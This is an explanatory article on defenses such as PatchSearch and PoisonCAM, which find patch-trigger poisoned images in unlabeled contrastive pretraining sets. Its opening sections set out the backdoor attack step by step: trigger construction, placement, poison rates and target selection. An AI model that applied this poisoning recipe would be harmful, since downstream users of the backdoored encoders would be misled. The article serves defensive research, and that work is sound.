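# Cluster-based patch search for poisoned images in contrastive pretraining sets

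## How poisoned images implant a backdoor during contrastive pretraining

Cluster-based patch search is a method for finding images that an attacker has planted in an unlabeled training set. These poisoned images carry a small pasted pattern called the trigger. A neural network trained on a set with a few hundred of them works normally on ordinary pictures, but it has a hidden response, called a backdoor: it tends to put pictures that carry the trigger into a category the attacker chose. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as PatchSearch, and a successor called PoisonCAM uses the same approach.

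Both versions of the defense respond to an attack that Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) tested on six ways of training an image network without labels, in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. Ajinkya Tejankar and Hamed Pirsiavash worked on both the attack and the first version of the defense. The search looks for the traces that this particular kind of poisoning leaves, so understanding it requires knowing how the poisoning works.

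### Encoders and pretraining without labels

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, called the image's embedding. For a ResNet-50, a standard design for image recognition, the vector has 2,048 entries. Images of similar things have embeddings that are close together, so a very simple second model can sort them. This model is usually a linear classifier, a single layer that scores each category with a weighted sum of the entries. To train it, users keep the encoder's weights frozen, compute embeddings for some labeled images, and fit the layer to them. Many users can fit their own classifiers on the same encoder, which is why *The Platonic Defense* (2026) calls backdoors in encoders a severe threat.

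Contrastive pretraining produces an encoder without any labels. The training program takes an image, makes two altered copies of it ("views") by random cropping, flipping and color changes, and adjusts the network until the two views get similar embeddings. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, set this up as a matching task, known as MoCo. Its loss simplifies to

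$$\text{loss} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{(q \cdot n_i - q \cdot p)/\tau}\Bigr)$$

Here $q$ and $p$ are the embeddings of two views of the same image. The sum runs over $K$ negatives $n_i$, the embeddings of other images held in a queue. The loss is low when $q$ is similar to $p$ and dissimilar to every negative. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in similarity. At MoCo's value of 0.07, raising the similarity of $q$ and $p$ by 0.1 divides every term of the sum by about four, so any feature that reliably makes two views look alike quickly lowers the loss.

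Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, showed that training can work without negatives. In their method, BYOL, one network predicts the embedding that a second network computes for the other view of the same image. The second network is a slowly updated average of the first. The loss is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between prediction and target. BYOL is not strictly contrastive, since nothing in it pushes different images apart, but it pulls views together as MoCo does, so "contrastive pretraining" includes it from here on.

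Masked autoencoders (MAE) are trained differently. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide 75% of an image's patches and train the network to fill in the missing pixels, without comparing two views.

All these methods are appealing because they can train on images in bulk. The MoCo experiments included a set of about 940 million public Instagram images. Nobody checks a collection that large by hand, and Saha and colleagues point out that doing so would take about as much work as labeling it.

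### The attack, step by step

The attacker in this scenario puts altered pictures on public websites and waits for a data-collection script to download them. The attacker has no hand in the training and needs no knowledge of the architecture, the optimizer or the settings. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) files such attacks under "data-poisoning-only", apart from those in which the attacker controls how the encoder trains. There are no labels to falsify either, so the attacker can only choose which pictures get the patch. The procedure on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of the ImageNet photo collection with about 127,000 training images, goes like this:

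1. The attacker picks a target category, say Rottweiler, and a trigger. The triggers are random 4×4 grids of colored pixels, enlarged with smooth interpolation to 50×50. On a 224×224 image that is about 5% of the area.
2. The attacker pastes the trigger at random positions on half of the category's 1,300 or so training images. That makes about 650 poisoned images, a poison rate of 0.5%.
3. The victim pretrains an encoder on the whole set.
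4. The victim fits a linear classifier on clean labeled images, 1% of the training set in the main experiment.
5. At test time the attacker shows the classifier a picture of something else with the trigger on it, and the classifier answers "Rottweiler".

Every poisoned image here shows a Rottweiler, and the attacker has only added a trigger to it. Tejankar and colleagues reuse this method and specify that the trigger stays clear of the outer 25% of the image on every side, so it always lies within the central 112×112 pixels.

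The attack can target a category that is absent from the original training set. Tejankar and colleagues added 700 poisoned food photographs to ImageNet-100 and then fitted a classifier for 101 kinds of food. Across four target dishes, the classifier put an average of 3,127 of 5,000 triggered images of other dishes into the target category.

### Counting the damage

The ImageNet-100 validation set has 5,000 images, 50 per category. To measure a backdoor, the experimenters paste the trigger on all of them and count the false positives (FP): images from the other 99 categories that the classifier puts in the target category. FP can therefore reach at most 50 × 99 = 4,950. Attack success rate (ASR) is the same count as a percentage:

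$$\text{ASR} = \frac{100 \cdot \text{FP}}{4950}$$

When Tejankar and colleagues ran the attack on BYOL, they counted an average of 2,079.6 FP across ten target categories. Dividing by 4,950 gives an ASR of 42.0%. A clean model, pretrained without poisoned images, had 24.8 FP on the same triggered images, or 0.5%, because any classifier makes some mistakes. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define ASR more loosely, over all triggered test images. The version above leaves out the target category's own images because classifying them correctly would count as a success.

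Patched accuracy is the share of triggered validation images that the classifier labels correctly. It drops somewhat even in a clean model because the patch covers part of the picture. In that BYOL experiment, the clean model fell from 65.7% without the trigger to 60.6% with it. The backdoored model scored 35.3% with the trigger, and the fair comparison is with the clean model's 60.6%.

The table below shows Saha and colleagues' results, averaged over ten pairs of target category and trigger. In cells with an arrow, the clean model's result comes first and the backdoored model's second. The last column is calculated from their counts using the ASR formula.

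| Pretraining method | Accuracy without trigger (%) | Patched accuracy (%) | FP on triggered images | ASR after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 49.9 → 50.1 | 47.0 → 42.5 | 22.8 → 461.1 | 9.3 |
| BYOL | 60.0 → 61.6 | 53.2 → 38.9 | 15.4 → 1,442.3 | 29.1 |
| MSF | 59.0 → 60.1 | 54.6 → 39.6 | 13.0 → 830.2 | 16.8 |
| Jigsaw | 19.2 → 20.2 | 17.0 → 17.8 | 47.4 → 57.6 | 1.2 |
| RotNet | 20.3 → 20.3 | 17.4 → 13.7 | 48.8 → 62.8 | 1.3 |

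MoCo-v2 is a revised MoCo. MSF extends BYOL by also pulling a view's embedding toward its nearest neighbors. Jigsaw and RotNet are older methods. Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, and RotNet trains one to predict how far an image has been rotated.

Such a backdoor is hard to notice because the encoder loses no accuracy on ordinary pictures, as the accuracy column shows. Fitting the classifier on more clean labels does not remove the backdoor. With 10% of the labels instead of 1%, mean FP rose to 606 for MoCo-v2, 1,872 for BYOL and 1,491 for MSF.

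FP varied widely around these averages, depending on the target category. For BYOL, it ranged from 289 for "vacuum cleaner" to 3,682 for "gas mask", and for MoCo-v2, from 96 for "pickup truck" to 1,480 for "tabby cat". For MSF with Rottweiler as the target, FP stayed at 14, about the clean model's level, yet patched accuracy fell from 53.9% to 38.8%. The trigger clearly caused errors, but the images were misclassified into categories other than the target. These were probably similar categories, because in a larger experiment on the full 1,000-category ImageNet, the five categories that gained the most false positives after an attack on Rottweiler were all dog breeds. FP can therefore understate an attack's effect, so it helps to read patched accuracy alongside it.

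FP counts are hard to compare across papers. With the same recipe and poison rate, Tejankar and colleagues got 2,080 for BYOL and 703 for MoCo-v2, while Saha and colleagues got 1,442 and 461, respectively.

### Why the trigger attaches to the category

Saha and colleagues hypothesize that the network learns to detect the trigger because this easily lowers its loss. The network has to give two random views of the same image similar embeddings. Two views of a Rottweiler photograph can look quite different, one showing mostly the head and the other mostly grass and legs, but the rigid trigger looks nearly the same in both. Since the trigger appears only on Rottweilers, the network would learn to treat it as a feature of Rottweiler pictures. At test time, its response to the trigger would be strong enough to outweigh the rest of the image.

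Another possible explanation is that random crops sometimes cut the trigger out of one view and leave it in the other. The loss then pulls "dog with trigger" toward "dog without trigger", which might directly associate the trigger with dogs. To test this, Saha and colleagues changed MoCo-v2's training so that for each poisoned image one view, chosen at random, came from the triggered version and the other from the clean original. If this explanation were right, the attack should have worked well, since every such pair now had the required form, but mean FP fell from 461.1 to 52.0.

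That is strong evidence that the trigger has to be visible in both views for the attack to work well. The one-view attack still has some effect, since its FP of 52.0 is more than twice the clean model's 22.8. A further run used the same one-view images plus an equal number of triggered images from random categories, with the trigger in both views. The extra images should have encouraged the network to learn to detect the trigger, but FP was only 46.8. So learning to detect the trigger is not enough for a strong attack, and the trigger also has to appear consistently with the same category.

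The untargeted variant of the attack fits this account. With the trigger on 5% of all training images, about 6,500 spread over every category, patched accuracy for MoCo-v2 fell by 4.9 points relative to a clean model. The targeted attack got a drop of 4.5 points out of 650 images. (The paper describes the untargeted drop as much lower than the targeted one. That holds against its 1% targeted runs, where the gap was 15 points, but not against the 0.5% runs.)

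Jigsaw and RotNet, which never pull two views together, provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Their encoders reach only about 20% accuracy, and a network that has learned little about Rottweilers can't readily associate a trigger with them. MAE is more informative because its accuracy is high, and its FP rose only from 13 to 82. But MAE did poorly with a linear classifier, so Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the entire network on the labeled images instead, and they leave open whether the fine-tuning or the absence of paired views kept the count low. Later results from Tejankar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning explains part of it. Fine-tuning a backdoored MoCo-v3 encoder, a newer MoCo on the same type of network as the MAE, reduced mean FP from 1,709 to 686, which is still far above 82.

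This mechanism does not apply to every backdoor attack on contrastive pretraining. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) describes an attack whose poisoned images contain both a reference object and a trigger, and which depends on one crop catching the object while the other catches the trigger. It proposes taking both crops from nearby regions as a countermeasure. The one-view experiment suggests that this should do little against Saha and colleagues' patch, because nearby crops would tend to both include the trigger. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) still labels the rigid-pattern account a hypothesis, and distinguishes it from attacks such as CTRL, which spreads its trigger over the whole image.

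### How many images the attacker needs

Saha and colleagues varied the poison rate for MoCo-v2 on ImageNet-100. At 1%, where every image of the target category carries the trigger, false positives averaged 1,683.2, an attack success rate of 34%. At 0.5%, they averaged 461.1. Doubling the number of poisoned images from 650 to 1,300 thus multiplied false positives by more than three and a half, perhaps partly because at 1% the network never sees the target category without the trigger. False positives kept falling at 0.2% and 0.1%, and at 0.05%, about 64 images, the backdoored model was almost indistinguishable from a clean one.

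The number of poisoned images may matter more than their percentage of the dataset. The authors suspect that a few hundred could suffice at a far lower rate in a much larger dataset with more pictures per category. Their one test of this used the full ImageNet at a rate of 0.1%, with all the Rottweiler images poisoned. FP rose from 52 to 1,013. That is an ASR of only 2% across the 49,950 validation images from other categories, but the trigger's effect also spread to other dog breeds, which isn't reflected in that figure. Later attacks have kept to a similar budget. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) gives 0.5% of the pretraining data as an example of the most its attacker can poison.

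### What the defender has to work with

Tejankar and colleagues assume only that the defender holds the unlabeled training set and can train models on it. The defender does not know the trigger, the target category, or even whether the set contains poisoned images. The defender also has no trusted clean dataset, and so cannot use Saha and colleagues' own remedy of distilling the backdoored encoder into a new one on clean images. The aim is to neutralize the backdoor while keeping the encoder about as accurate as before.

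These conditions rule out most defenses that worked for supervised classifiers. One example is Activation Clustering, which shares with PatchSearch the idea that poisoned images group together inside the network. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a classifier on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for each training image. They separate the activations by label and run k-means, an algorithm that splits points into k groups around k centers, on each label with k = 2. If stop signs with a sticker on them have been mislabeled as speed-limit signs, one group holds the real speed-limit signs and the other holds the stop signs. In their experiments, more than 99% of poisoned samples landed in a separate group from the legitimate ones.

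K-means returns two groups whether or not a class contains poisoned images, so a second test is needed to tell whether it does. Chen and colleagues propose comparing the sizes of the two groups, since clean classes tend to split about evenly and poisoned ones do not. Another option is the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups describe the data. A third is to retrain without the suspect group and check whether the new model assigns those images their stated label.

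Tejankar and colleagues set the method aside because without labels there are no classes to split. Splitting all 127,000 images in two would more likely separate, say, animals from objects, with the 650 poisoned images mixed into one half. The method would fail here even with labels. Saha and colleagues' attacker poisons half of the target category, so a perfect split would give two groups of equal size, which counts as clean under the size test. The retraining test also fails, because it only works if the poisoned images truly belong to a different category. These images are Rottweilers with a patch added, so a new model would still classify them as Rottweilers.

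A defender can still use the way images group together to find the trigger. Saha and colleagues plotted embeddings of 50 triggered validation images among 500 clean ones from ten categories. In the clean model, the triggered images were scattered across the plot, but in the backdoored model they sat close to the target category. Training on the poisoned set gives the defender a model in which the trigger moves images in this way.

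PatchSearch therefore begins by letting the attack succeed. The defender trains a first encoder, the defense model, on the whole suspect set. The search then clusters that model's embeddings, cuts out the patch that seems to determine an image's cluster, and checks whether adding the patch to other images moves them into the same cluster. A small classifier trained on the patches that moved the most images then scans the whole training set, and the defender removes every image it flags. The defender trains a new encoder, the final model, on the remaining images. The two encoders can differ in architecture and training method, and Tejankar and colleagues deliberately choose a defense model that is easy to attack. When they used a small ResNet-18 trained with MoCo-v2 as the defense model, the backdoor was too weak for the search to find the poisoned images reliably, so they trained the final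 MoCo-v2 ResNet-18 on a set filtered using a more vulnerable encoder.

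## Clustering the embeddings of a model trained on the poisoned set

After training the defense model, the defender computes an embedding for every training image and groups the embeddings with k-means. The algorithm starts from $l$ provisional centers and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its embeddings and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to make the total squared distance between embeddings and their centers small:

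$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f(x_i) - c_{y_i} \rVert^2$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is the index of its cluster, and $c_{y_i}$ is that cluster's center. Tejankar and colleagues use 1,000 clusters for the roughly 127,000 images of ImageNet-100. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PoisonCAM, uses the same number of clusters.

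The clusters replace the missing class labels. A cluster center can supply the weights that a linear classifier would otherwise learn from labeled images. PatchSearch scores image $x$ for cluster $j$ by the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the center:

$$s_j(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot c_j}{\lVert f(x)\rVert \, \lVert c_j\rVert}$$

The 1,000 centers thus act as a classifier with 1,000 unnamed categories, and an image's label is its own cluster. The rest of the search depends on this classifier, because a saliency map has to explain some output and the flip test requires categories that an image can move between.

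The clusters also narrow the search. With 650 poisoned images among 127,000, a random sample of 8,000 would contain only about 41 of them. If the poisoned images are concentrated in a few clusters, the defender can test a couple of images from each cluster and drop the clusters where nothing looks suspicious.

The average cluster holds 127 images, but k-means clusters can vary in size. A category of 1,300 images would fill about ten clusters if it clustered cleanly, and 650 poisoned images would fill about five if they separated from everything else. It is less clear than the defense papers suggest that the poisoned images do separate.

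### Poisoned images among clean ones

Tejankar and colleagues expect poisoned images to group together because, in a plot by Saha and colleagues, triggered validation images sit near the target category. The plot uses t-SNE, which arranges embeddings in two dimensions so that close neighbors stay close. The triggered images in the plot come from ten categories, whereas the poisoned training images the defender wants to find all belong to the target category. The plot is therefore good evidence that the trigger pulls images from other categories toward the target category, but weak evidence that the poisoned training images form their own clusters.

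Tejankar and colleagues ran a more direct test on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 pictures in ten classes. They poisoned some of the airplanes and ranked the clusters by how suspicious their images were. Removing the top 10% of clusters removed every poisoned image. But airplanes make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the same result could occur if the poisoned airplanes were clustered with the clean ones and all of them were removed.

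*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* found that poisoned and clean images of the target category do overlap. Most of its experiments use a whole-image trigger that changes selected frequencies, and 1% of the training data is poisoned. To measure the overlap, the experimenters draw $n$ images from each class and add $n$ poisoned images as an extra class. They then take $m$ other clean images of the target category, call this set $T$, and look up the $k$ nearest neighbors of each among the images they drew. The entanglement ratio of class $c$ is the average share of those neighbors that belong to $c$:

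$$\text{ER}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in T}\frac{\text{number of } x\text{'s neighbors in class } c}{k}$$

For MoCo on CIFAR100, a similar set with 100 classes, the ratio was about 31% for the poisoned images and about the same for the target category itself. Neighbors picked at random would give each of the 101 groups about 1%. A clean target image therefore had about as many poisoned neighbors as clean ones from its own category, as one would expect if the two were thoroughly mixed. In classifiers trained with labels, by contrast, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbors than images of an unrelated class. (The paper gives $n$ = 800 and $m$ = 1,000, which cannot be right for CIFAR100, since it has only 600 images per class.)

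On CIFAR10, the experimenters repeated the measurement with a 5×5 patch at random positions instead of a whole-image trigger, and again found more overlap in contrastive encoders than in supervised ones. The overlap may be less complete for patches, though. SCAn, a detector that looks for two distinct populations of embeddings within a class, caught 63.3% of the images poisoned with a patch but only 28.0% of those with the frequency trigger when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of clean images.

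Activation Clustering failed against the frequency trigger even when the experimenters supplied labels, because the poisoned class got a lower silhouette score than some clean classes. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* reports the same failure on CIFAR10 against its own attack.

However, the entanglement ratio only considers the neighbors of clean images. Poisoned images could form a tight group in the middle of the target category. They would then be neighbors of many clean images while their own nearest neighbors were mostly each other, and k-means might still put them in clusters of their own. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* provides some evidence for this. In an encoder trained on CIFAR10 with SimCLR, a contrastive method similar to MoCo, triggered images were far closer to one another than images of any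 clean class were. Their average distance was 0.0 on the paper's normalized scale, compared with at least 0.56 for every clean class. The paper bases a filter on this density.

### Why the overlap does not defeat the search

PatchSearch can work when a cluster mixes poisoned and clean images, as long as pasting the trigger onto other images moves them into that cluster. Suppose a cluster holds 60 images of Rottweilers with the trigger and 60 without. Pasting a patch of fur from a clean image onto a picture of a teapot should rarely move the teapot into that cluster, but pasting the trigger should often do so, even though half the cluster is clean.

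Poisoned images are easy to sample even when they are completely mixed with clean images of the target category. If the target category fills ten clusters and half of its images carry the trigger, poisoned images make up about 50% of those clusters, a hundred times their share of the whole set. With two random images from each cluster, the chance that all 20 are clean is $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million.

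Mixing would be a bigger problem if the attacker poisoned a small part of a category. If 5% of the images in those ten clusters had the trigger, a sample of 20 would contain no poisoned images 36% of the time. On ImageNet-100, 5% is about 65 images, too few for Saha and colleagues' attack to have much effect on MoCo-v2. But they suspect that a few hundred poisoned images are enough to implant a backdoor when the dataset is much larger, and those images could be a small minority of their category.

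Overlap may also make the trigger harder to locate within an image. The center of a mixed cluster is an average of dog features and trigger features, so a saliency map could highlight the dog. PoisonCAM depends more heavily on separate clusters, because Qian and colleagues assume that poisoned images fall into a "cluster of triggers" and that covering the trigger sends an image back to its true cluster. In a mixed cluster, an image of a Rottweiler may well stay in the same cluster after its trigger is covered, because it still shows a Rottweiler. PoisonCAM can still get some signal, because it also measures how far an image moves from the cluster's center when part of it is covered.

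The best evidence that the search can work despite overlap is its result with a BYOL defense model, where 99.5% of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support from networks that learn embeddings and clusters together. The poisoned networks clustered clean images almost normally but put triggered images in the wrong clusters, to a degree that varied by dataset. PatchSearch instead runs k-means after training, so these results may not carry over exactly.

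### Choosing a defense model

If the trigger barely moves images between clusters, the flip test cannot distinguish it from an ordinary patch, so the defense model must have learned the backdoor well. The table shows this for the encoders Tejankar and colleagues tried. ViT-B is the transformer they trained with MoCo-v3. The last three columns give the percentage of poisoned images among the 5, 20 and 100 with the highest poison scores.

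| Defense model | Poison rate (%) | ASR (%) | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 0.5 | 42.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 84.0 |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 0.5 | 34.5 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 73.5 |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 1.0 | 51.2 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| ResNet-18, MoCo-v2 | 0.5 | 14.2 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 30.9 |

The MoCo-v2 result is about a hundred times better than picking images at random, but it is still a failure because the next step trains a classifier on patches from the top 20, and nearly half of those patches would come from clean images.

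The results behind the 52.5% average probably vary widely between target categories. In the MoCo-v2 encoders, the attack produced 103 false positives for "ambulance" and 115 for "pickup truck", but 1,902 for "tabby cat". The search may have worked well for some categories and hardly at all for others, which would also explain why the top 5 were no purer than the top 20. In one ViT-B comparison, all of the top 20 were poisoned for "Rottweiler" (1,412 false positives) and 80% were poisoned for "ambulance" (749).

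Tejankar and colleagues used ViT-B, a more vulnerable encoder, in its place. Swapping encoders works because the filter removes poisoned images from the dataset, so any encoder can be trained on what remains. A MoCo-v2 encoder trained on the filtered set had 37.2 false positives on triggered images, compared with 35.4 for one trained without poisoned data.

The defense model was also trained without i-CutMix, an augmentation that pastes pieces of other images into each training image. i-CutMix weakens the backdoor, cutting BYOL's false positives from 2,080 to 365. This helps a final model, but it would make the trigger harder to find with a defense model.

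A defender can't check whether a particular defense model has learned the backdoor, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. The defender has to choose a model based on experiments like these, where the trigger is known. Even a strong backdoor may not be enough for PatchSearch to work well. When Qian and colleagues reran PatchSearch on ViT-B encoders with strong backdoors, it did far worse than Tejankar and colleagues reported.

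### Training it for less time

Training the defense model adds a full pretraining run, which takes longer than any other step the method adds. For ViT-B, Tejankar and colleagues report about 16 hours for training and 1.5 hours for the search. To see whether a shorter run would be enough, they measured the attack every 20 epochs (passes through the training set) over a 200-epoch BYOL run. Qian and colleagues did the same for ViT-B with MoCo-v3. The table gives false positives on triggered images.

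| Epoch | Rottweiler, BYOL | Ambulance, BYOL | Laptop, MoCo-v3 | Goose, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73 | 68 | 114 | 115 |
| 40 | 392 | 66 | 416 | 181 |
| 60 | 3,145 | 285 | 2,390 | 566 |
| 80 | 1,787 | 262 | 2,368 | 705 |
| 100 | 2,690 | 1,042 | 2,238 | 1,223 |
| 200 | 1,927 | 896 | 2,593 | 1,758 |

For Rottweiler and "laptop", the attack was near or above its final strength by epoch 60. The Rottweiler encoder was still improving at that point, with 53.1% accuracy on clean images against 66.4% at the end. For "ambulance" and "goose", the attack was at about a third of its final strength at epoch 60. Epoch 100 is the earliest point in the table where all four attacks were strong.

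Both papers conclude that the defense model need not train to convergence. At ViT-B's speed, stopping at epoch 100 would save about 8 hours. Counting the search and a full 16-hour run for the final model, the total would fall by about a quarter, from 33.5 hours to 25.5. But the two studies measured only the strength of the attack at these checkpoints, not how well the search performed on them. The defender also cannot monitor the false positives to decide when to stop, so a cautious defender would train well past epoch 60.

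### How many clusters

Qian and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 100 to 2,000 in PoisonCAM, with Rottweiler as the target. They counted a retrieved patch as correct if it contained any part of the trigger. Accuracy rose with the number of clusters at first and then leveled off. How much of the trigger each patch captured and how closely the two areas matched both improved at first and then fluctuated. Total search time kept rising, while the time per image stayed roughly constant.

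The early gain has two possible causes. First, smaller clusters may isolate the trigger better. An average cluster holds 1,270 images at 100 clusters, about as many as a whole category, but only about 64 at 2,000. Second, the search scores more images when there are more clusters. It scores about 8,000 images at the standard setting of 1,000 clusters, or eight per cluster, which suggests about 800 at 100 clusters and 16,000 at 2,000. Scoring more images may explain some of the improvement, particularly since Tejankar and colleagues got good results with only 100 clusters when they scored more images in each.

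## Locating the candidate trigger patch with saliency maps

After every training image has been assigned to a cluster, PatchSearch looks for the part of each image that led to its cluster assignment. In a poisoned image, that part may be the trigger. PatchSearch computes a saliency map, which shows how much each region of an image contributes to a model's output, and cuts out the square with the highest values as the candidate patch. Clean images yield candidate patches too, because every map has a highest region. The flip test later separates triggers from harmless patches.

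### How Grad-CAM works

PatchSearch makes its maps with Grad-CAM, a technique for showing which parts of an image lead a classifier to a particular answer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers turn an image into a stack of grids. Each grid, called a channel, records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. One channel might respond to fur and another to wheels. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns can be as complex as parts of objects and the grids still preserve their location.

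The first step is to choose a score $y$ to explain, such as the classifier's score for "Rottweiler". A backward pass through the network then gives the gradient of $y$, which is how much $y$ would change if each entry of each channel changed slightly. Averaging the gradient over the $Z$ positions of channel $k$ gives that channel's weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

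Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the response of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The heatmap adds up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

A position is "hot" when the channels that raise the score respond strongly there. Positions with negative totals often belong to other objects, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that keeping these positions made the maps less accurate.

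The heatmap is coarse because it has only as many cells as the layer it comes from, which is 14×14 for VGG-16 and 7×7 for ResNet-18. On a 224×224 image, each ResNet-18 cell covers a 32×32-pixel square, so a 50-pixel trigger touches two or three cells in each direction. The map therefore has to be enlarged to the size of the image before it can be used to crop out a patch.

ViT-B has no convolutional layers, but it represents an image as a 14×14 grid of vectors. Grad-CAM can treat each entry of those vectors as a channel.

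### Using a cluster center as the class

An encoder trained without labels has no "Rottweiler" score. However, Selvaraju and colleagues note that $y$ can be any differentiable output, and Tejankar and colleagues take advantage of this. Their score is the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the center of its own cluster. With $c$ as that center, the channel weights become

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\left(\frac{f(x)\cdot c}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}\right)$$

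and the heatmap formula stays the same.

In a ResNet, each entry of the embedding is the average of one channel in the last layer, so the derivative has a simple form. Writing $f$ for the embedding and $s$ for its cosine similarity to the center,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z\lVert f\rVert}\left(\frac{c_k}{\lVert c\rVert} - s\,\frac{f_k}{\lVert f\rVert}\right)$$

A channel gets a positive weight if it is more prominent in the center than in the image, after scaling by $s$. The map therefore highlights what makes an image typical of its cluster, which may or may not be the trigger.

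In an invented example with two channels, the first responds only to the trigger and the second only to fur. Suppose a poisoned image has the embedding (1, 1). If every image in its cluster has the trigger but the amount of visible fur varies, the center might be (1, 0.5). The trigger channel then gets a positive weight and the fur channel a negative one, so the map highlights the trigger. If half the images are instead clean Rottweilers, the center might be (0.5, 1). The signs then reverse, and the map highlights the fur.

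The example illustrates the problem of mixed clusters, but it follows from the formula and does not show how often real maps miss the trigger. PatchSearch can also tolerate many misses, because only the 20 highest-scoring patches go on to the next step. The map therefore has to locate the trigger in only about 20 of the poisoned images the search examines.

### Earlier defenses for classifiers with labels

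Tejankar and colleagues cite two earlier defenses that also use Grad-CAM to find triggers. Both check images given to a trained classifier, whereas PatchSearch checks training images.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) computes a heatmap for the class that the classifier predicts and keeps the region where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum. Since this region can include harmless parts of the image, it also computes heatmaps for other likely classes and subtracts the overlap. It then pastes the remaining region onto clean test images and counts how many the classifier assigns to the originally predicted class. As a control, it fills the same region with random noise, because a large patch can cause errors just by covering the object. The method needs class scores and a set of images known to be clean.

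*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the trigger instead of testing it. It blanks out the image region with the highest saliency, fills the gap with an image-generating network, and passes the repaired image to the classifier. The defender sets the saliency threshold for removal using labeled test images, choosing the largest region that can be replaced without losing much accuracy. The image-generating network also needs clean training images, which can be unlabeled.

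Without labels or trusted images, PatchSearch has to use cluster centers as classes and run the flip test on images from the suspect set.

PatchSearch's task is also harder because a poisoned training image of a Rottweiler contains two things that could explain its cluster, the trigger and the dog. When a stop sign with a flower sticker is classified as a speed-limit sign, the sticker is the only thing in the picture that supports that classification.

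### Cutting out a window of the right size

PatchSearch cuts out the $w \times w$ window that contains the highest heatmap values. The default is $w = 60$ for a trigger 50 pixels wide. The extra 10 pixels help because the heatmap is coarse. The window can be up to 5 pixels off-center from the trigger in any direction and still contain all of it. The trigger fills at most 69% of the window.

In practice, a defender does not know how big the trigger is. Tejankar and colleagues suggest running the search with several values of $w$ and comparing the poison scores, which count how many other images a patch moves into its own cluster. The defender keeps the $w$ whose scores have the highest relative standard deviation (standard deviation divided by mean).

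A window should separate triggers from other patches only if it is about the right size. If $w$ is much too small, even a window on the trigger captures only a piece of it, and no patch moves many images. If $w$ is much too large, almost any patch moves many images because it covers most of whatever it is pasted on. Tejankar and colleagues explain in their slides that, at the right size, a few patches should score much higher than the others.

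The table shows an invented example. For each $w$, there are five patches, and the last score belongs to the one poisoned image.

| $w$ | Poison scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4, 5, 5, 6, 10 | 6 | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 10, 15, 15, 20, 440 | 100 | 170 | 1.70 |
| 180 | 300, 500, 600, 700, 900 | 600 | 200 | 0.33 |

The rule picks 60. The standard deviation alone would have picked 180, where the scores are spread out mainly because they are all large. Dividing by the mean corrects for the size of the scores.

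Tejankar and colleagues tested the rule on triggers 50 pixels wide, with values of $w$ from 10 to 200. The search was most accurate when $w$ was near 50. In every setting they plotted, the $w$ with the highest relative standard deviation also gave the purest top 20. They then tested the rule on larger triggers in BYOL encoders, with Rottweiler as the target. For a 75-pixel trigger, the defense reduced false positives from 1,588 to 25. For a 100-pixel trigger, which covers a fifth of the image, it reduced them from 2,482 to 35.

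The rule adds computing time because the defender must repeat the scoring for each value of $w$. A search takes about 1.5 hours for ViT-B, so ten values could take up to 15 hours, nearly as long as training the defense model. The defender could reduce this time by reusing the clusters and heatmaps, which do not depend on $w$.

### PoisonCAM's random masks

Qian and colleagues replace Grad-CAM with PoisonCAM because they found that Grad-CAM's maps often missed the trigger. PoisonCAM covers different parts of an image to see which parts keep the image in its cluster.

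For each image, the program makes 256 copies and blacks out a random square in each copy. The squares are 60 pixels wide, the same size as the patch the program will later cut out. A square that runs off one edge continues on the opposite side, so pixels near the edge are covered as often as those in the middle.

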